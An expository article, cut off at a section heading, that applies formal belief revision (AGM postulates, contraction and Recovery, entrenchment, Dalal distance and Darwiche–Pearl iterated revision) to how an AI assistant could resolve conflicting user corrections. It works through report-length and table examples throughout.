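# Resolving conflicts among accumulated user corrections with formal belief revision

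## The problem of corrections that cannot all be followed

Belief revision is the branch of logic that studies how a set of accepted sentences should change when a new, conflicting sentence is added. It took shape in the mid-1980s from work on databases and philosophical work on rational changes of opinion. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic of Belief Revision* (2006) traces most of the field to a 1985 paper by Carlos Alchourrón, Peter Gärdenfors and David Makinson, whose initials give the AGM model its name.

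The same problem now arises for AI assistants that remember what a user has told them from one task to the next. A correction is a user's statement of how the assistant should behave differently from now on, such as an instruction to delete temporary files before finishing a job. Corrections accumulate, and assistants often go against them. *TellOnce* (Zhou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) examined 32 transcripts, each about a million tokens long, of people working with coding agents and extracted 142 cases in which an agent did something its user had already corrected. The problem is harder when corrections conflict, because the assistant then cannot follow all of them even if it tries.

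### One page and all the figures

A user tells an assistant that reports should fit on one page. Some weeks later, the user adds that a report for the board should include all the figures. A report with all the figures does not fit on one page, and no instruction can change that. Then the user mentions that the report now due is for the board.

Here b stands for "the report fits on one page", d for "the report is for the board" and f for "the report includes all the figures". The second correction is d → f ("if d, then f"), and the fixed fact, h, is f → ¬b ("if f, then not b"). If d and d → f are true, so is f, and f and h together imply ¬b. But the first correction is b, so b, d → f, h and d cannot all be true.

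The contradiction needs all four. Take away any one of them and some possible report makes the other three true:

| Sentence given up | A report that fits the other three |
|---|---|
| b | A board report with all the figures, longer than a page |
| d → f | A one-page board report with some figures left out |
| h | A board report with all the figures, on one page |
| d | A one-page report for someone else, with some figures left out |

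Two of these repairs are of little use. Nobody can choose to give up h, and giving up d would mean telling the user that the report is not for the board. That leaves giving up the page limit or the board rule, and consistency alone gives no reason to prefer one to the other.

Any two or three of the four sentences are consistent, so an assistant that checked each new correction against each old one separately would find no conflict. But the problem existed before the user mentioned the board, because b, d → f and h together imply ¬d. An assistant that had worked out what its instructions implied would have concluded that the report was not for the board, which the user never said and surely never meant.

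In logic, a sentence is a statement that is either true or false, including statements built from simpler ones with "not", "and", "or" and "if". A possible world is a complete way things might be, which makes every sentence either true or false. Three letters, each true or false, give eight possible worlds. A sentence is a logical consequence of others if it is true in every world where they are all true. Only one of the eight worlds satisfies b, d → f and h together: a one-page report, not for the board, without all the figures. Since d is false in that world, ¬d follows from the three sentences. Once the assistant accepts d and holds h fixed, three worlds remain: a long report with every figure, a one-page report with some missing, and a long report with some missing, which breaks both corrections. The assistant has to choose among these three for this report.

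A belief set is a set of sentences that contains everything that follows logically from it. If it contains b, it also contains "b or x" for every sentence x, so no actual reasoner has thought of all its members. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Isaac Levi interprets a belief set as what someone is committed to believing, whether or not they have thought of it. A belief base is a finite list of the sentences that the agent holds in their own right, without their consequences. Before the last message, the assistant's base is b, d → f and h. The sentence ¬d is in the belief set but not in the base, so if the assistant gives up b, ¬d loses its support and is removed too.

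### A mistake, a change of mind or an exception

Suppose the assistant drops the page limit and writes the long report. This could be right for different reasons. The limit may have been a mistake from the start, because the user never wanted it for anything with figures. The user may have wanted it and since changed their mind. Or the user may still want it, but only for ordinary reports.

Logicians distinguish revision from update. Revision means adding a sentence to a set of beliefs and removing enough of the others to keep the set consistent, on the assumption that the removed sentences were wrong. Update means changing beliefs because the world has changed. Entering a 5 per cent pay rise in a staff database is an update, since the old salary was correct when someone entered it. Learning more about a world that has not changed calls for revision. Hirofumi Katsuno and Alberto Mendelzon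 drew this distinction in *On the difference between updating a knowledge base and revising it* (1992) and argued that no single set of rules could serve for both.

In the standard example, a table has either a book or a magazine on it, but not both. If someone tells you that there is a book on the table, you revise your beliefs and conclude that there is no magazine. If someone instead tells you that a book has just been put there, you should not conclude that there is no magazine, since it may have been there all along.

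Konieczny's *Dynamics of Beliefs* explains that revision and update treat possible worlds differently. Revision picks the most plausible of the worlds that the new sentence allows. Update takes each world that the agent still thought possible and replaces it with the nearest world that the new sentence allows. At the start, the agent considers two worlds possible, one with only a book on the table and one with only a magazine. Revising by "there is a book" keeps the book-only world and discards the other. Updating by the same sentence also keeps the book-only world, but changes the magazine-only world into one with both on the table.

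The same is true of wishes. Suppose an assistant knows that a user wants either a summary or a chart at the top of each report, but not both, and the assistant has forgotten which. "It was the chart I wanted" rules out the summary, but "Start putting in a chart" does not, because a user who used to get a summary may now want both.

Researchers disagree about how deep the difference between revision and update goes. *A Kripke-Lewis semantics for belief update and belief revision* (Bonanno, 2024) compares the formal conditions on the two operations and finds that six of the eight AGM conditions on revision also hold for update. The other two are stronger versions of conditions on update. One of them requires the agent to keep all its existing beliefs when a new sentence is consistent with them. Update does not guarantee this. In the table, "there is a book" was consistent with everything you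 believed, but you still had to give up "not both".

In the board example, revision and update can give the same result for today's report. Before the user mentions the board, the assistant's sentences allow only one possible world, so moving that world to its nearest neighbour is the same as picking the nearest world, provided both operations measure nearness the same way. The results can still differ for last month's reports. The reports that the assistant cut to one page may need redoing if the page limit was a mistake, but they were fine if the user changed their mind.

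Friedman and Halpern, in *Modeling Belief in Dynamic Systems Part II*, point out that revision can handle a changing world as long as the truth of each sentence does not change over time. "The user wants one-page reports" is tacitly about the present, so it can become false. Adding a date, as in "in March the user wanted one-page reports", prevents this. Friedman and Halpern also show that once every sentence carries a time, update comes very close to satisfying the requirements of revision. An assistant that dates its corrections can thus record a change of mind without declaring the old correction false, though it still has to work out whether the user changed their mind.

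If the user wants one page for ordinary reports and full figures for the board, the first correction was only worded too broadly. Nothing was false and nothing has changed, so neither operation quite describes the exception. Rewriting b as ¬d → b, "if the report is not for the board, it fits on one page", makes it consistent with d → f, h and d. Deleting b would have removed the limit from every report. Zhou and colleagues built their system with this in mind. For each correction, it extracts the requested behaviour and its scope, conditions and exceptions, and it does not activate a rule whose scope it cannot settle.

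The user's words may give little indication of why two corrections conflict. "This one's for the board" fits a mistake, a change of mind and an exception equally well, so an assistant that does not ask has to guess.

### A theory that began with legal codes

An obvious objection to treating corrections as beliefs is that "Reports should fit on one page" is an instruction, and instructions are neither true nor false. The worlds in the board example avoid this difficulty by describing finished reports, so b is true of a report that obeys the correction and false of one that does not. Whether a logic of belief suits instructions is still a fair question, and the history of the subject is relevant to it.

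Alchourrón and Makinson studied changes in legal codes in papers of 1981 and 1982, before they worked with Gärdenfors. They wanted to know what remains of a code when a legislator repeals something that follows from several of its rules at once. Gärdenfors had been working on conditional sentences. The AGM model thus grew partly out of an attempt to formalise changes in norms, which are rules that require, forbid or permit something. According to *Normative Change* (Maranhão, Casini and colleagues, 2022), the AGM approach was also the first formal model of such changes.

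Maranhão and colleagues give an example with almost the same structure as the board report. Under one regulation, Brasilia is the capital of Brazil and the federal administration must be located in the capital. A new rule then places the administration in Rio de Janeiro. This is consistent with each of the older rules alone but contradicts the two together, and the legislator has not said which to drop. If Brasilia remains the capital, the administration no longer has to be located in the capital, and it becomes unclear what to do with any budget the law assigns to the capital for housing it. If the administration must still be in the capital, Brasilia can no longer be the capital. If both older rules are dropped, the country has no capital in law. Maranhão and colleagues conclude that logic should be used to set out these outcomes and that the choice should be left to legal argument.

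Courts also make exceptions, as an example from the same survey shows. Police with a search order may examine a suspect's property, but they need a different order to intercept communications. Brazil's Superior Court of Justice treated messages stored on a seized phone as communication in 2014 and as stored data in 2016. In *Riley v. California* (2014), a related case about searches during an arrest, the United States Supreme Court kept the general power to search but made an exception for the digital contents of phones, which is the legal counterpart of ¬d → b.

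Law has terms for these differences that belief revision lacks. Lawyers distinguish whether a rule belongs to the code (its validity) from whether it applies (its efficacy). The page limit, for example, could remain valid but not apply to a board report. Lawyers also distinguish between cancelling a rule retroactively, as of the day it was enacted, and ending it from now on, which is close to the difference between correcting a mistake and changing one's mind. The basic AGM model has no dates or exceptions, and according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people who apply it to norms have had to modify it rather extensively. Corrections are close to the theory's original subject, law, so applying the theory to them raises difficulties that legal theorists have already found.

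### Text, rankings and weights

How an assistant can handle a conflict between corrections depends on how it stores them. The simplest way is as text. TellOnce keeps a library of written rules outside the model and leaves the model unchanged, which makes the library something like a belief base. A person can read the library, find the rule about the page limit and delete it.

A plausibility ranking orders the possible worlds from most to least plausible. After accepting a new sentence, the agent believes whatever is true in the highest-ranked worlds where that sentence holds. If the long report with every figure ranks above the one-page report with some figures missing, the assistant drops the page limit when the user mentions the board. If the order is reversed, it drops the board rule. The list of corrections doesn't include this ranking, so an assistant that keeps only the list must get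 the preference from somewhere else.

Corrections can also go into the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model responds. Fine-tuning means training a finished model a little further, for instance on examples of one-page reports. An adapter is a small set of trained weights added to a model whose own weights stay fixed; low-rank adapters, known as LoRA, are a common kind. A task vector is the difference between a model's weights after fine-tuning and before it:

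τ = θ(after) − θ(before)

Here θ is the full list of weights and τ is the change that the correction made to them. A correction in this form has no sentence b to look up or delete, and logical consistency has no direct meaning. Two task vectors from the same model can always be added, even if one moves the model towards short reports and the other towards complete ones. Running the model shows whether the sum produces a good board report.

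Researchers have proposed five approaches to this problem. AGM revision accepts the new correction and keeps as much of the rest as consistency allows. Iterated revision keeps a ranking of the possibilities and updates it after every correction, so each correction also affects how the assistant responds to the next. A third approach keeps the corrections in a prioritised list and lets the higher-priority ones prevail. A fourth gives no correction automatic priority and treats them all as votes, or as evidence about what the user wants. The fifth, from machine learning, trains corrections into adapters or task vectors and combines the weights.

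## AGM revision: accept the new correction and keep as much as possible

Users are the authorities on what they want. Someone who corrects an assistant has usually just seen how it applied the earlier instructions, so the newest correction is based on more information than the old ones. If the assistant weighed every correction before deciding whether to accept it, users would have to argue for their own preferences. The assistant should also preserve the old corrections. A user who set a page limit and later asks for British spelling hasn't lifted the limit and shouldn't have to repeat it. The natural policy is to follow the newest correction and keep everything else that doesn't conflict with it.

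AGM revision makes this policy precise. According to *AGM Belief Revision, Semantically* (Falakh, Rudolph and Sauerwald, 2021), it assumes that the new information is correct beyond doubt, while the old beliefs may be wrong or out of date. In order of priority, the agent accepts the new sentence, avoids contradiction, and keeps as much as it can of its old beliefs. The assumption is strong for a scientist with a surprising measurement. It suits a user's statement about their own wishes better, although the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls Success, the postulate that the agent always accepts the new sentence, the most controversial of the basic postulates for revision.

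### The eight postulates

Let K be a belief set and let p and q be sentences. Cn(A) is the set of everything that follows logically from A. K + p is Cn(K ∪ {p}), the result of adding p to K and drawing the consequences without removing anything. If K contains ¬p, then K + p is inconsistent and contains every sentence. K * p is the result of revising K by p. The symbol ∈ means "is in", ∉ means "is not in", ⊆ means "is contained in" and ∧ means "and".

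| Postulate | Condition | What it demands of an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Closure | K * p = Cn(K * p) | Accept whatever follows from what it accepts |
| Success | p ∈ K * p | Accept the new correction |
| Inclusion | K * p ⊆ K + p | Adopt nothing beyond what the old beliefs and the new correction jointly imply |
| Vacuity | If ¬p ∉ K, then K + p ⊆ K * p | Give up nothing if the new correction is consistent with the old beliefs |
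| Consistency | If p is consistent, so is K * p | Avoid contradiction, unless the new correction contradicts itself |
| Extensionality | If p and q are logically equivalent, then K * p = K * q | Treat "at most one page" and "no longer than one page" alike |
| Superexpansion | K * (p ∧ q) ⊆ (K * p) + q | Conclude no more from p and q together than from revising by p and then adding q |
| Subexpansion | If ¬q ∉ K * p, then (K * p) + q ⊆ K * (p ∧ q) | Conclude no less, provided q is consistent with the result of revising by p |

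Superexpansion and Subexpansion matter when a message makes two points at once. Suppose that if the assistant learned only that a report was for the board, it would conclude that the report runs longer than a page and have no view about whether to print it in colour. If the user says "This one's for the board, and print it in colour", the assistant must still conclude that the report runs longer than a page.

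Vacuity causes trouble in the board example. The figures rule, d → f, is consistent with the page limit b and the fixed fact h, so under Vacuity the assistant cannot give anything up when the user adds the rule. An assistant that obeys the postulates therefore has to accept the unwanted consequence ¬d, that the report is not for the board.

This odd result comes from treating instructions as beliefs. If b describes reports, then they all fit on a page, and a rule about long board reports can only mean that there are none. Reading b as a request would allow for cases the user had not thought of, but the postulates apply to beliefs. When the user later mentions the board, the assistant therefore has to revise against a belief that the user never stated.

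### Contraction, remainders and selection functions

Revision involves two tasks, making room for the new sentence and adding it. Contraction does the first. K ÷ p is the result of removing p from K without adding anything, and the Levi identity, named after Isaac Levi, defines revision in terms of it:

K * p = (K ÷ ¬p) + p

To accept p, the agent first stops believing ¬p and then adds p, which can no longer cause a contradiction. With belief sets, the removal has to come first, because if the agent added p while still believing ¬p, it would believe every sentence in the language, and nothing in the set would show which beliefs it had started with.

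Contraction should remove no more than it has to. The natural candidates for K ÷ p are the largest subsets of K that do not imply p, which logicians call remainders. In the board example the assistant must contract by ¬d. Since h is fixed, only worlds that satisfy h count as possible, and h takes part in every inference. Three kinds of board report are then possible, and each gives one remainder:

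- Allowing for a one-page board report with some figures missing keeps b, the page limit.
- Allowing for a long board report with all the figures keeps d → f, the figures rule, and also ¬d → b, which limits only the other reports to a page.
- Allowing for a long board report with some figures missing keeps neither correction in full, though it does keep ¬d → b.

Choosing a single remainder loses the least, but it makes the agent too opinionated. *Severe Withdrawal (and Recovery)* (Rott and Pagnucco, 1997) points out that revising this way always leaves the agent with a view on every question the language can express. Suppose the user has never said whether reports should be in colour. Each remainder allows only one possibility in which the report is for the board, and in that possibility the report is either in colour or not. The assistant would therefore acquire a belief about colour just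 from learning that the report is for the board.

In *On the logic of theory change*, Alchourrón, Gärdenfors and Makinson (1985) solved this with partial meet contraction. A selection function picks out the best remainders, and the agent keeps only the beliefs they have in common. If two remainders tie for best, the agent gives up any belief that is in only one of them. Full meet contraction is the cautious extreme, in which the agent keeps only what all the remainders have in common.

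An operation satisfies the six basic postulates for contraction exactly when it is a partial meet contraction. Five of these postulates resemble those for revision. The result of removing p from K must be closed under logical consequence, be part of K, exclude p unless p is a logical truth, equal K if p was not in K, and not depend on how p is worded. Under the sixth, recovery, removing p and then adding it back restores every original belief. If the selection function also chooses remainders by a transitive preference, so that A is preferred to C whenever A is preferred to B and B to C, then the Levi identity gives a revision that satisfies all eight postulates above.

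### Entrenchment

An agent can compare sentences instead of remainders. Gärdenfors proposed ordering them by entrenchment, which is how reluctant the agent should be to give them up. A law of nature, for instance, should usually be more entrenched than a single observation because it explains more. The notation p ≤ q means that p is no more entrenched than q, and p < q means that p is less entrenched.

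The ordering has to meet five conditions. It is transitive. If p implies q, then p ≤ q, because an agent that gives up q has to give up p as well. A conjunction is as entrenched as its weaker part. The sentences outside a consistent K come at the bottom, and only logical truths come at the top. When the agent gives up p, it keeps another belief q exactly when

p < (p ∨ q),

where ∨ means "or". The rule is hard to interpret in the abstract, but it makes good sense in the board example. The assistant is giving up ¬d, so it keeps b if ¬d ∨ b is more entrenched than ¬d. The sentence ¬d ∨ b is equivalent to d → b, "if the report is for the board, it fits on one page". By the same test, it keeps d → f if d → f is more entrenched than ¬d.

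The two corrections cannot both pass. With h fixed, d → b and d → f together imply ¬d, so their conjunction is no more entrenched than ¬d. A conjunction is as entrenched as its less entrenched part, so at least one of the two corrections is no more entrenched than ¬d and fails. The assistant keeps the more entrenched correction, or gives up both if they are equally entrenched.

The result therefore depends on whether the user cares more about keeping board reports short or about including all the figures in them. A sensible assistant would ask, because K contains both corrections but does not compare them, so the ordering has no other source. *From Doyle to AGM* (Almeida and Casals, 2026) criticizes the whole theory on the same grounds, since it requires a preference structure but gives little guidance on how to get one from users or data. The paper adds that revision is hard to compute.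 In the worst case it is co-NP-complete, which means that no known algorithm is always efficient, though it is easy with only three letters.

### The most plausible worlds

All these methods amount to the same thing, which is easiest to see with possible worlds. Write [K] for the worlds in which everything in K is true and [p] for those in which p is true. Now rank all the worlds by plausibility, with those in [K] ahead of all others. Any two worlds must be comparable, but ties are allowed. Adam Grove pictured such a ranking in 1988 as a set of spheres around [K], with less plausible worlds further out. Katsuno and Mendelzon proved the version for languages with finitely many letters:

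An operator satisfies all eight postulates if and only if, for every belief set K, there is such a ranking for which [K * p] always consists of the most plausible worlds in [p].

Picking the most plausible worlds satisfies the postulates. Every chosen world makes p true, which gives Success. If some worlds in [K] already make p true, they are the most plausible ones in [p], so the agent keeps all its old beliefs and only adds p, as Inclusion and Vacuity require. Conversely, and more surprisingly, every operator that obeys the postulates behaves as if it had a ranking. Revising K by a sentence true in only two worlds shows how they rank. If only one remains possible, it is the more plausible, and if both do, they are tied. Superexpansion and Subexpansion ensure that these comparisons form a single order.

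The last step depends on the language. Falakh and colleagues extended the theorem to every logic that defines consequence by truth in possible worlds, and found that the comparisons do not always form a transitive order. Transitivity is guaranteed in a language with "or", but it can fail in Horn logic, which allows only simple if-then rules such as "if it's for the board and it's final, include the figures". An assistant that stores its corrections only as such rules could therefore obey the postulates while preferring world A to B, B to C and C to A.

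### The board report, worked through

Before the user mentions the board, the assistant's only possible world is (b, ¬d, ¬f). It now has to revise by d. Under the theorem, this means choosing the most plausible of the three board reports that h allows, which requires a rule for ranking them.

Dalal (1988), in *Investigations Into a Theory of Knowledge Base Revision*, measured the distance between two worlds by the number of letters that are true in one and false in the other, and treated the worlds nearest to [K] as the most plausible. He wanted to accept the new information, keep as much of the old as possible, and avoid arbitrary choices between equally good results, which he called fairness. Suppose an agent believes two sentences and then learns that they are not both true. Dalal's method concludes that exactly one is true, since either can be kept by changing a single letter. If the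 agent holds the two as a single conjunction, four earlier methods keep only the new sentence, and so allow that both may be false. If the agent lists them separately, two of the four agree with Dalal's method. Dalal thought the answer should not depend on whether the sentences are joined or listed separately.

For the board report, the distances are:

| Board report | Letters changed | Corrections broken |
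|---|---|---|
| One page, some figures missing | d | Figures rule |
| Longer than a page, some figures missing | d, b | Both |
| Longer than a page, all the figures | d, b, f | Page limit |

Dalal's method therefore keeps the page limit and drops the figures rule. A shortcut gives the same answer without listing worlds. The old belief set is equivalent to b ∧ ¬d ∧ ¬f, and only ¬d conflicts with the message. Replacing ¬d with d gives b ∧ d ∧ ¬f.

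This is a poor way to guess what the user wants. The figures rule was written for this situation, and the assistant drops it the first time it applies. Even more strangely, the ranking makes a report that breaks both corrections more plausible than one that breaks only the page limit, because the count treats ¬f as a belief worth saving in its own right. The assistant believed ¬f only because it followed from b and h, so once b is gone there is no reason to keep it. In a belief base, ¬f would disappear along with b. It is also unclear whether counting letters is the right measure.

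Full meet revision uses an even simpler ranking, in which all the worlds outside [K] are tied. The assistant then considers all three board reports possible. It no longer believes b, because two of them are longer than a page, and it no longer believes d → f, because two of them leave out figures. It keeps only d, h and what follows from them.

When a new sentence contradicts K, full meet revision keeps only that sentence and its consequences, so it also discards corrections unrelated to the conflict, such as an earlier request for British spelling. Hans Rott calls it "amnesic" for this reason. Yet both full meet revision and Dalal's method satisfy all eight postulates, as Aravanis (2025) explains in *Machine Learning as Iterated Belief Change à la Darwiche and Pearl*.

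The postulates permit every possible answer here. Any non-empty subset of the three board reports is the most plausible group under some ranking, so there are seven possible results. In one, the assistant writes the long report with all the figures, which is probably what the user wants. In another, that report ties with the one-page version, and the assistant believes that it must follow exactly one of the two corrections but doesn't know which, so it would be a good time to ask the user.

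The AGM postulates thus guarantee less than "keep as much as possible" suggests. Vacuity preserves all the old corrections when the new one doesn't conflict with them. When there is a conflict, the postulates ensure that the agent chooses coherently, but they still allow it to discard every earlier correction, so any protection against that has to come from the ranking.

The assistant also cannot use the revised belief set to work out what the user wants for the next ordinary report. The set contains d, so it contains both "if the report is not for the board, it fits on one page" and "if the report is not for the board, it is longer than a page", which are trivially true. The assistant's conclusions about ordinary reports depend on how the ranking changed when it accepted d, and the eight postulates barely constrain that change.

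### Recovery

Sometimes a user withdraws a correction without putting anything in its place, as in "forget what I said about the cover". That calls for contraction, and here the theory's most disputed postulate comes in. In symbols, Recovery is

K ⊆ (K ÷ p) + p.

AGM contraction satisfies the recovery postulate, which says that giving up a belief p and then accepting it again restores all the original beliefs. To stop believing p, the agent keeps every world it already considered possible and adds only worlds in which p is false. Accepting p again rules out the added worlds and leaves the original ones. This is often reasonable. If you believe you have a dollar in your pocket, then doubt it, then find the dollar, you return to your original beliefs.

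The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives two cases in which Recovery looks wrong. In one, you have read in a book that Cleopatra had a son and a daughter. A friend tells you that the book was a novel, so you stop believing that she had a child. Then a reliable source tells you that she had a child. Recovery then requires you to believe again that she had both a son and a daughter, although your only evidence for that was the novel.

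In the other case, you believe that George is a mass murderer and therefore a criminal. You then learn something that makes you give up the belief that he is a criminal, so you also give up the belief that he is a mass murderer. Later you discover that he is a shoplifter. Shoplifters are criminals, so Recovery also restores your belief that he is a mass murderer.

Assistants can run into the same problem. Suppose a user wants a logo and a date on every cover, then says that covers no longer need either, and later asks for at least one of the two. Under Recovery, the assistant must go back to requiring both. This happens because the original request implied the conditional "if the cover has a logo or a date, it has both". The user never said this, but it stayed in the belief set after the contraction removed the request.

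Defenders of Recovery have explained these cases in several ways. Makinson, reviewing *Recovery recovered* (2001), blamed the use of belief sets, which keep no record of why the agent believes anything. Anyone who hears the Cleopatra story knows that both beliefs came from the novel, but K does not contain that information. *Recovery recovered* argues that people mean to give up more than they mention. On learning that the book is a novel, you also abandon "if Cleopatra had a child, she had a son and a daughter", and without that belief, Recovery causes no problem. This seems right about Cleopatra, but the assistant still has to work out how much the user meant to withdraw.

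Chopra, Ghose and Meyer, in *Iterated revision and the axiom of recovery*, argue that whether old beliefs should return depends on where the messages come from. If one source gives you a reason to drop a belief and then takes that reason back, your old beliefs should return. If the later message comes from a different source, they should not, because the original reason for doubt still stands. An assistant with a single user has only one source, so on this view Recovery should hold for it. But the same user can say "ignore my last message" or "have a logo or a date after all", and only the first is a clear request to restore both the logo and the date. The user's intent therefore seems to matter as much as the source of the message.

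*Characterization of AGM Belief Contraction in Terms of Conditionals* (2023) instead reads K ÷ p as what the agent believes now and would still believe on the supposition that p is false. This makes Recovery entirely natural. "If p, then q" is trivially true whenever p is false, so the agent keeps it under that supposition, and it restores q when p returns. The paper allows that Recovery may be open to question as an account of what happens when someone actually loses a belief, which is the kind of change a user wants when cancelling a correction.

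Another response is to replace Recovery with Core-retainment, which allows an agent to drop a belief only if that belief contributes in some way to the fact that K implies p. Any operation on belief sets that satisfies Core-retainment also satisfies Recovery, even though Core-retainment sounds much weaker. Chopra and colleagues count this in Recovery's favour, since it is hard to define minimal loss without bringing the postulate back.

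Rott and Pagnucco developed the best-known alternative, severe withdrawal. When the agent gives up p, it keeps another belief q only if q is more entrenched than p (p < q), whereas AGM contraction requires p < (p ∨ q). AGM contraction admits the most plausible worlds in which p is false but leaves out equally plausible worlds in which p is true. Rott and Pagnucco argue that equally plausible worlds should be treated alike, so severe withdrawal admits both.

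With Dalal's ranking, AGM contraction by ¬d admits one new world, the one-page board report, and the assistant still believes b. Severe withdrawal also admits a long report for someone other than the board, because that world is only one letter away, so the assistant loses the page limit for ordinary reports. If the assistant then adds d, both methods give the same one-page board report. In general, for every AGM contraction there is a severe withdrawal that yields exactly the same revisions, and Recovery has no counterpart among the eight revision postulates. The dispute therefore affects an assistant only when a user takes back a correction without replacing it.

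In those cases, severe withdrawal avoids Recovery, but it can remove unrelated beliefs. For any two beliefs that are not logical truths, giving up at least one of them means losing the other as well, because they can't each be more entrenched than the other. A scholar who believes that her car is outside and that Shakespeare wrote *The Tempest* would lose the second belief by giving up the first, or vice versa. For an assistant, cancelling a rule about file names might also cancel one about tone. Rott and Pagnucco call this property a "bitter pill" that their principles oblige them to swallow. A reviewer of the published version, *Severe withdrawal (and recovery)* (2000), doubted the principles themselves, on the grounds that deciding to withdraw a belief already lowers its standing, so beliefs that used to rank below it may now rank above it and need not be removed.

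The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (revised July 2026) still lists as an open problem how to construct a plausible contraction on belief sets that does without Recovery. Recovery may not be the only difficulty, since Hansson (2019) proved in *Impossibility Results for Belief Contraction* that three weak and plausible conditions on contraction cannot all hold together.

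## Iterated revision: rank the possibilities and re-rank them with each correction

The AGM postulates cover one revision at a time, which is enough if the user makes only one correction. If more may follow, the assistant also needs a new plausibility ranking, because the next correction may contradict something it now believes. Booth and Meyer point out in *Admissible and Restrained Revision* (2011) that the postulates determine which worlds come at the top of the new ranking but do not restrict the order of the rest.

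Let b now stand for "the answer is brief" and t for "the answer uses tables". There are four kinds of answer: bt (brief, with tables), b¬t (brief, no tables), ¬bt (long, with tables) and ¬b¬t (long, no tables). An assistant with no opinion ranks all four equally. When the user says "Be brief", bt and b¬t move to the top, and the postulates allow any order for the other two. The assistant may rank long answers without tables above long answers with them. If the user then says "Not brief, after all", this assistant concludes that the user doesn't want tables, even though the user never mentioned them.

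The postulates constrain a sequence of corrections until the first conflict. If the second correction is consistent with the beliefs that result from the first, applying them one after the other gives the same beliefs as applying both at once, as Friedman and Halpern note in *Belief Revision: A Critique* (2001). Once a correction contradicts the current beliefs, the result depends on the part of the ranking that the postulates do not specify.

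### Why a belief set is not enough

Suppose Ana wants tables in every answer, while Ben wants them in brief answers and nowhere else. Neither has said how long answers should be. Both now say "Be brief", and their assistants arrive at the same belief set, in which the answer is brief and has tables. Then both say "Not brief". Ana's answers should still have tables and Ben's should not, but an assistant that kept only its belief set could not tell the two users apart.

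Dalal's method fails in this way. Because it changes as few letters as possible, it gives Ben long answers with tables.

Darwiche and Pearl (1997), in *On the Logic of Iterated Belief Revision*, argued that the AGM postulates are too weak to preserve conditional beliefs, which are beliefs about what would be true if the agent learned something else. Ben's assistant starts with the conditional belief that if answers are long, they have no tables, but the AGM postulates allow it to drop that belief when Ben asks for brevity. Darwiche and Pearl added four postulates to address this.

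These postulates apply to belief states, which contain a ranking as well as a belief set. Let E be a belief state and B(E) its belief set, the sentences the agent believes. E * p is the state after revising by p, and E * p * q is the state after revising by p and then by q.

| Postulate | Condition | What it demands of an assistant |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | If q implies p, then B(E * p * q) = B(E * q) | "Be brief" followed by "Be brief and use tables" has the same result as the longer request alone |
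| C2 | If q implies ¬p, then B(E * p * q) = B(E * q) | "Be brief" followed by "Not brief" has the same result as "Not brief" alone |
| C3 | If p ∈ B(E * q), then p ∈ B(E * p * q) | If "It's for the board" alone would lead to tables, asking for tables beforehand must not prevent them |
| C4 | If ¬p ∉ B(E * q), then ¬p ∉ B(E * p * q) | If "It's for the board" alone would leave tables possible, asking for tables beforehand must not rule them out |

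Given the AGM postulates, each of these is equivalent to a condition on the ranking. Write v > w if world v is more plausible than world w, and v ≥ w if it is at least as plausible. When the agent revises by p:

- C1: worlds where p is true keep their order relative to one another.
- C2: worlds where p is false keep their order relative to one another.
- C3: if p is true in v and false in w, and v > w before the revision, then v > w after it.
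- C4: if p is true in v and false in w, and v ≥ w before the revision, then v ≥ w after it.

The p-worlds can rise past the others but can't fall behind them, and neither group changes its internal order. These rules are enough to give Ana and Ben the right answers. Ben's ranking starts with ¬b¬t above ¬bt. By C2, "Be brief" doesn't change the order of those two, so when he says "Not brief" the assistant drops the tables.

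The example also explains a dispute about whether the postulates are consistent. Freund and Lehmann showed that C2 contradicts the AGM postulates. Friedman and Halpern trace the contradiction to the assumption that the result of a revision depends only on the belief set. Under that assumption, the assistant must treat Ana and Ben alike, which C2 forbids. The conflict disappears if the result depends on the whole state.

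Aravanis, Peppas and Williams (2019) proved in *Observations on Darwiche and Pearl's Approach for Iterated Belief Revision* that the four postulates are inconsistent with Rohit Parikh's principle of relevance, under which revising beliefs on one subject should leave beliefs on unconnected subjects alone. Just before Ben says "Not brief", his assistant believes b and t, which have no letter in common. Under Parikh's principle, the tables should therefore stay, but C2 removes them. C2 gives the better result here because Ben did connect the two subjects, although his assistant's belief set no longer shows it.

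### Natural, lexicographic and restrained revision

The four postulates still permit many ways of re-ranking. Three of them show how much the choice matters. Each is a short procedure for revising by p:

- **Natural revision**, usually credited to Craig Boutilier, moves the most plausible p-worlds to the top and leaves all other worlds in their old order.
- **Lexicographic revision**, due to Abhaya Nayak, moves every p-world above every world where p is false and keeps the old order within each group.
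- **Restrained revision**, due to Booth and Meyer, moves the most plausible p-worlds to the top and leaves the rest in order, except that it breaks ties in favour of p.

Natural revision changes the ranking as little as the postulates allow, and lexicographic revision as much. In *Iterated belief revision*, Liberatore (2025) describes natural revision as applying the new sentence only to the situation the agent currently thinks most plausible, and lexicographic revision as applying it to every situation.

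The table below starts from no opinion. The user says "Be brief" and then "Use tables". The last two rows show alternative third instructions. An equals sign marks a tie.

| Correction | Natural | Lexicographic | Restrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| None yet | bt = b¬t = ¬bt = ¬b¬t | bt = b¬t = ¬bt = ¬b¬t | bt = b¬t = ¬bt = ¬b¬t |
| "Be brief" | bt = b¬t > ¬bt = ¬b¬t | bt = b¬t > ¬bt = ¬b¬t | bt = b¬t > ¬bt = ¬b¬t |
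| "Use tables" | bt > b¬t > ¬bt = ¬b¬t | bt > ¬bt > b¬t > ¬b¬t | bt > b¬t > ¬bt > ¬b¬t |
| Third: "Not brief" | ¬bt = ¬b¬t > bt > b¬t | ¬bt > ¬b¬t > bt > b¬t | ¬bt > bt > b¬t > ¬b¬t |
| Or third: "Not both" | b¬t > bt > ¬bt = ¬b¬t | ¬bt > b¬t > ¬b¬t > bt | b¬t > bt > ¬bt > ¬b¬t |

After two corrections, all three assistants believe the answer should be brief and have tables. But their rankings already differ, and the third correction reveals the difference.

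If the user says "Not brief", natural revision leaves the assistant with no preference about tables. The earlier request for tables raised only bt, the best answer at the time, and left the two long answers tied. Lexicographic and restrained revision both ranked the long answer with tables above the one without, so under either method the assistant still uses tables.

If the user instead says "Not both", lexicographic revision keeps the tables and gives up brevity. Natural and restrained revision keep brevity and give up the tables, because they left the brief answer without tables ranked above the long answer with tables. All three operators satisfy the AGM postulates for belief states and all four Darwiche–Pearl postulates, so the postulates do not determine the result in either case.

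### The request that natural revision forgets

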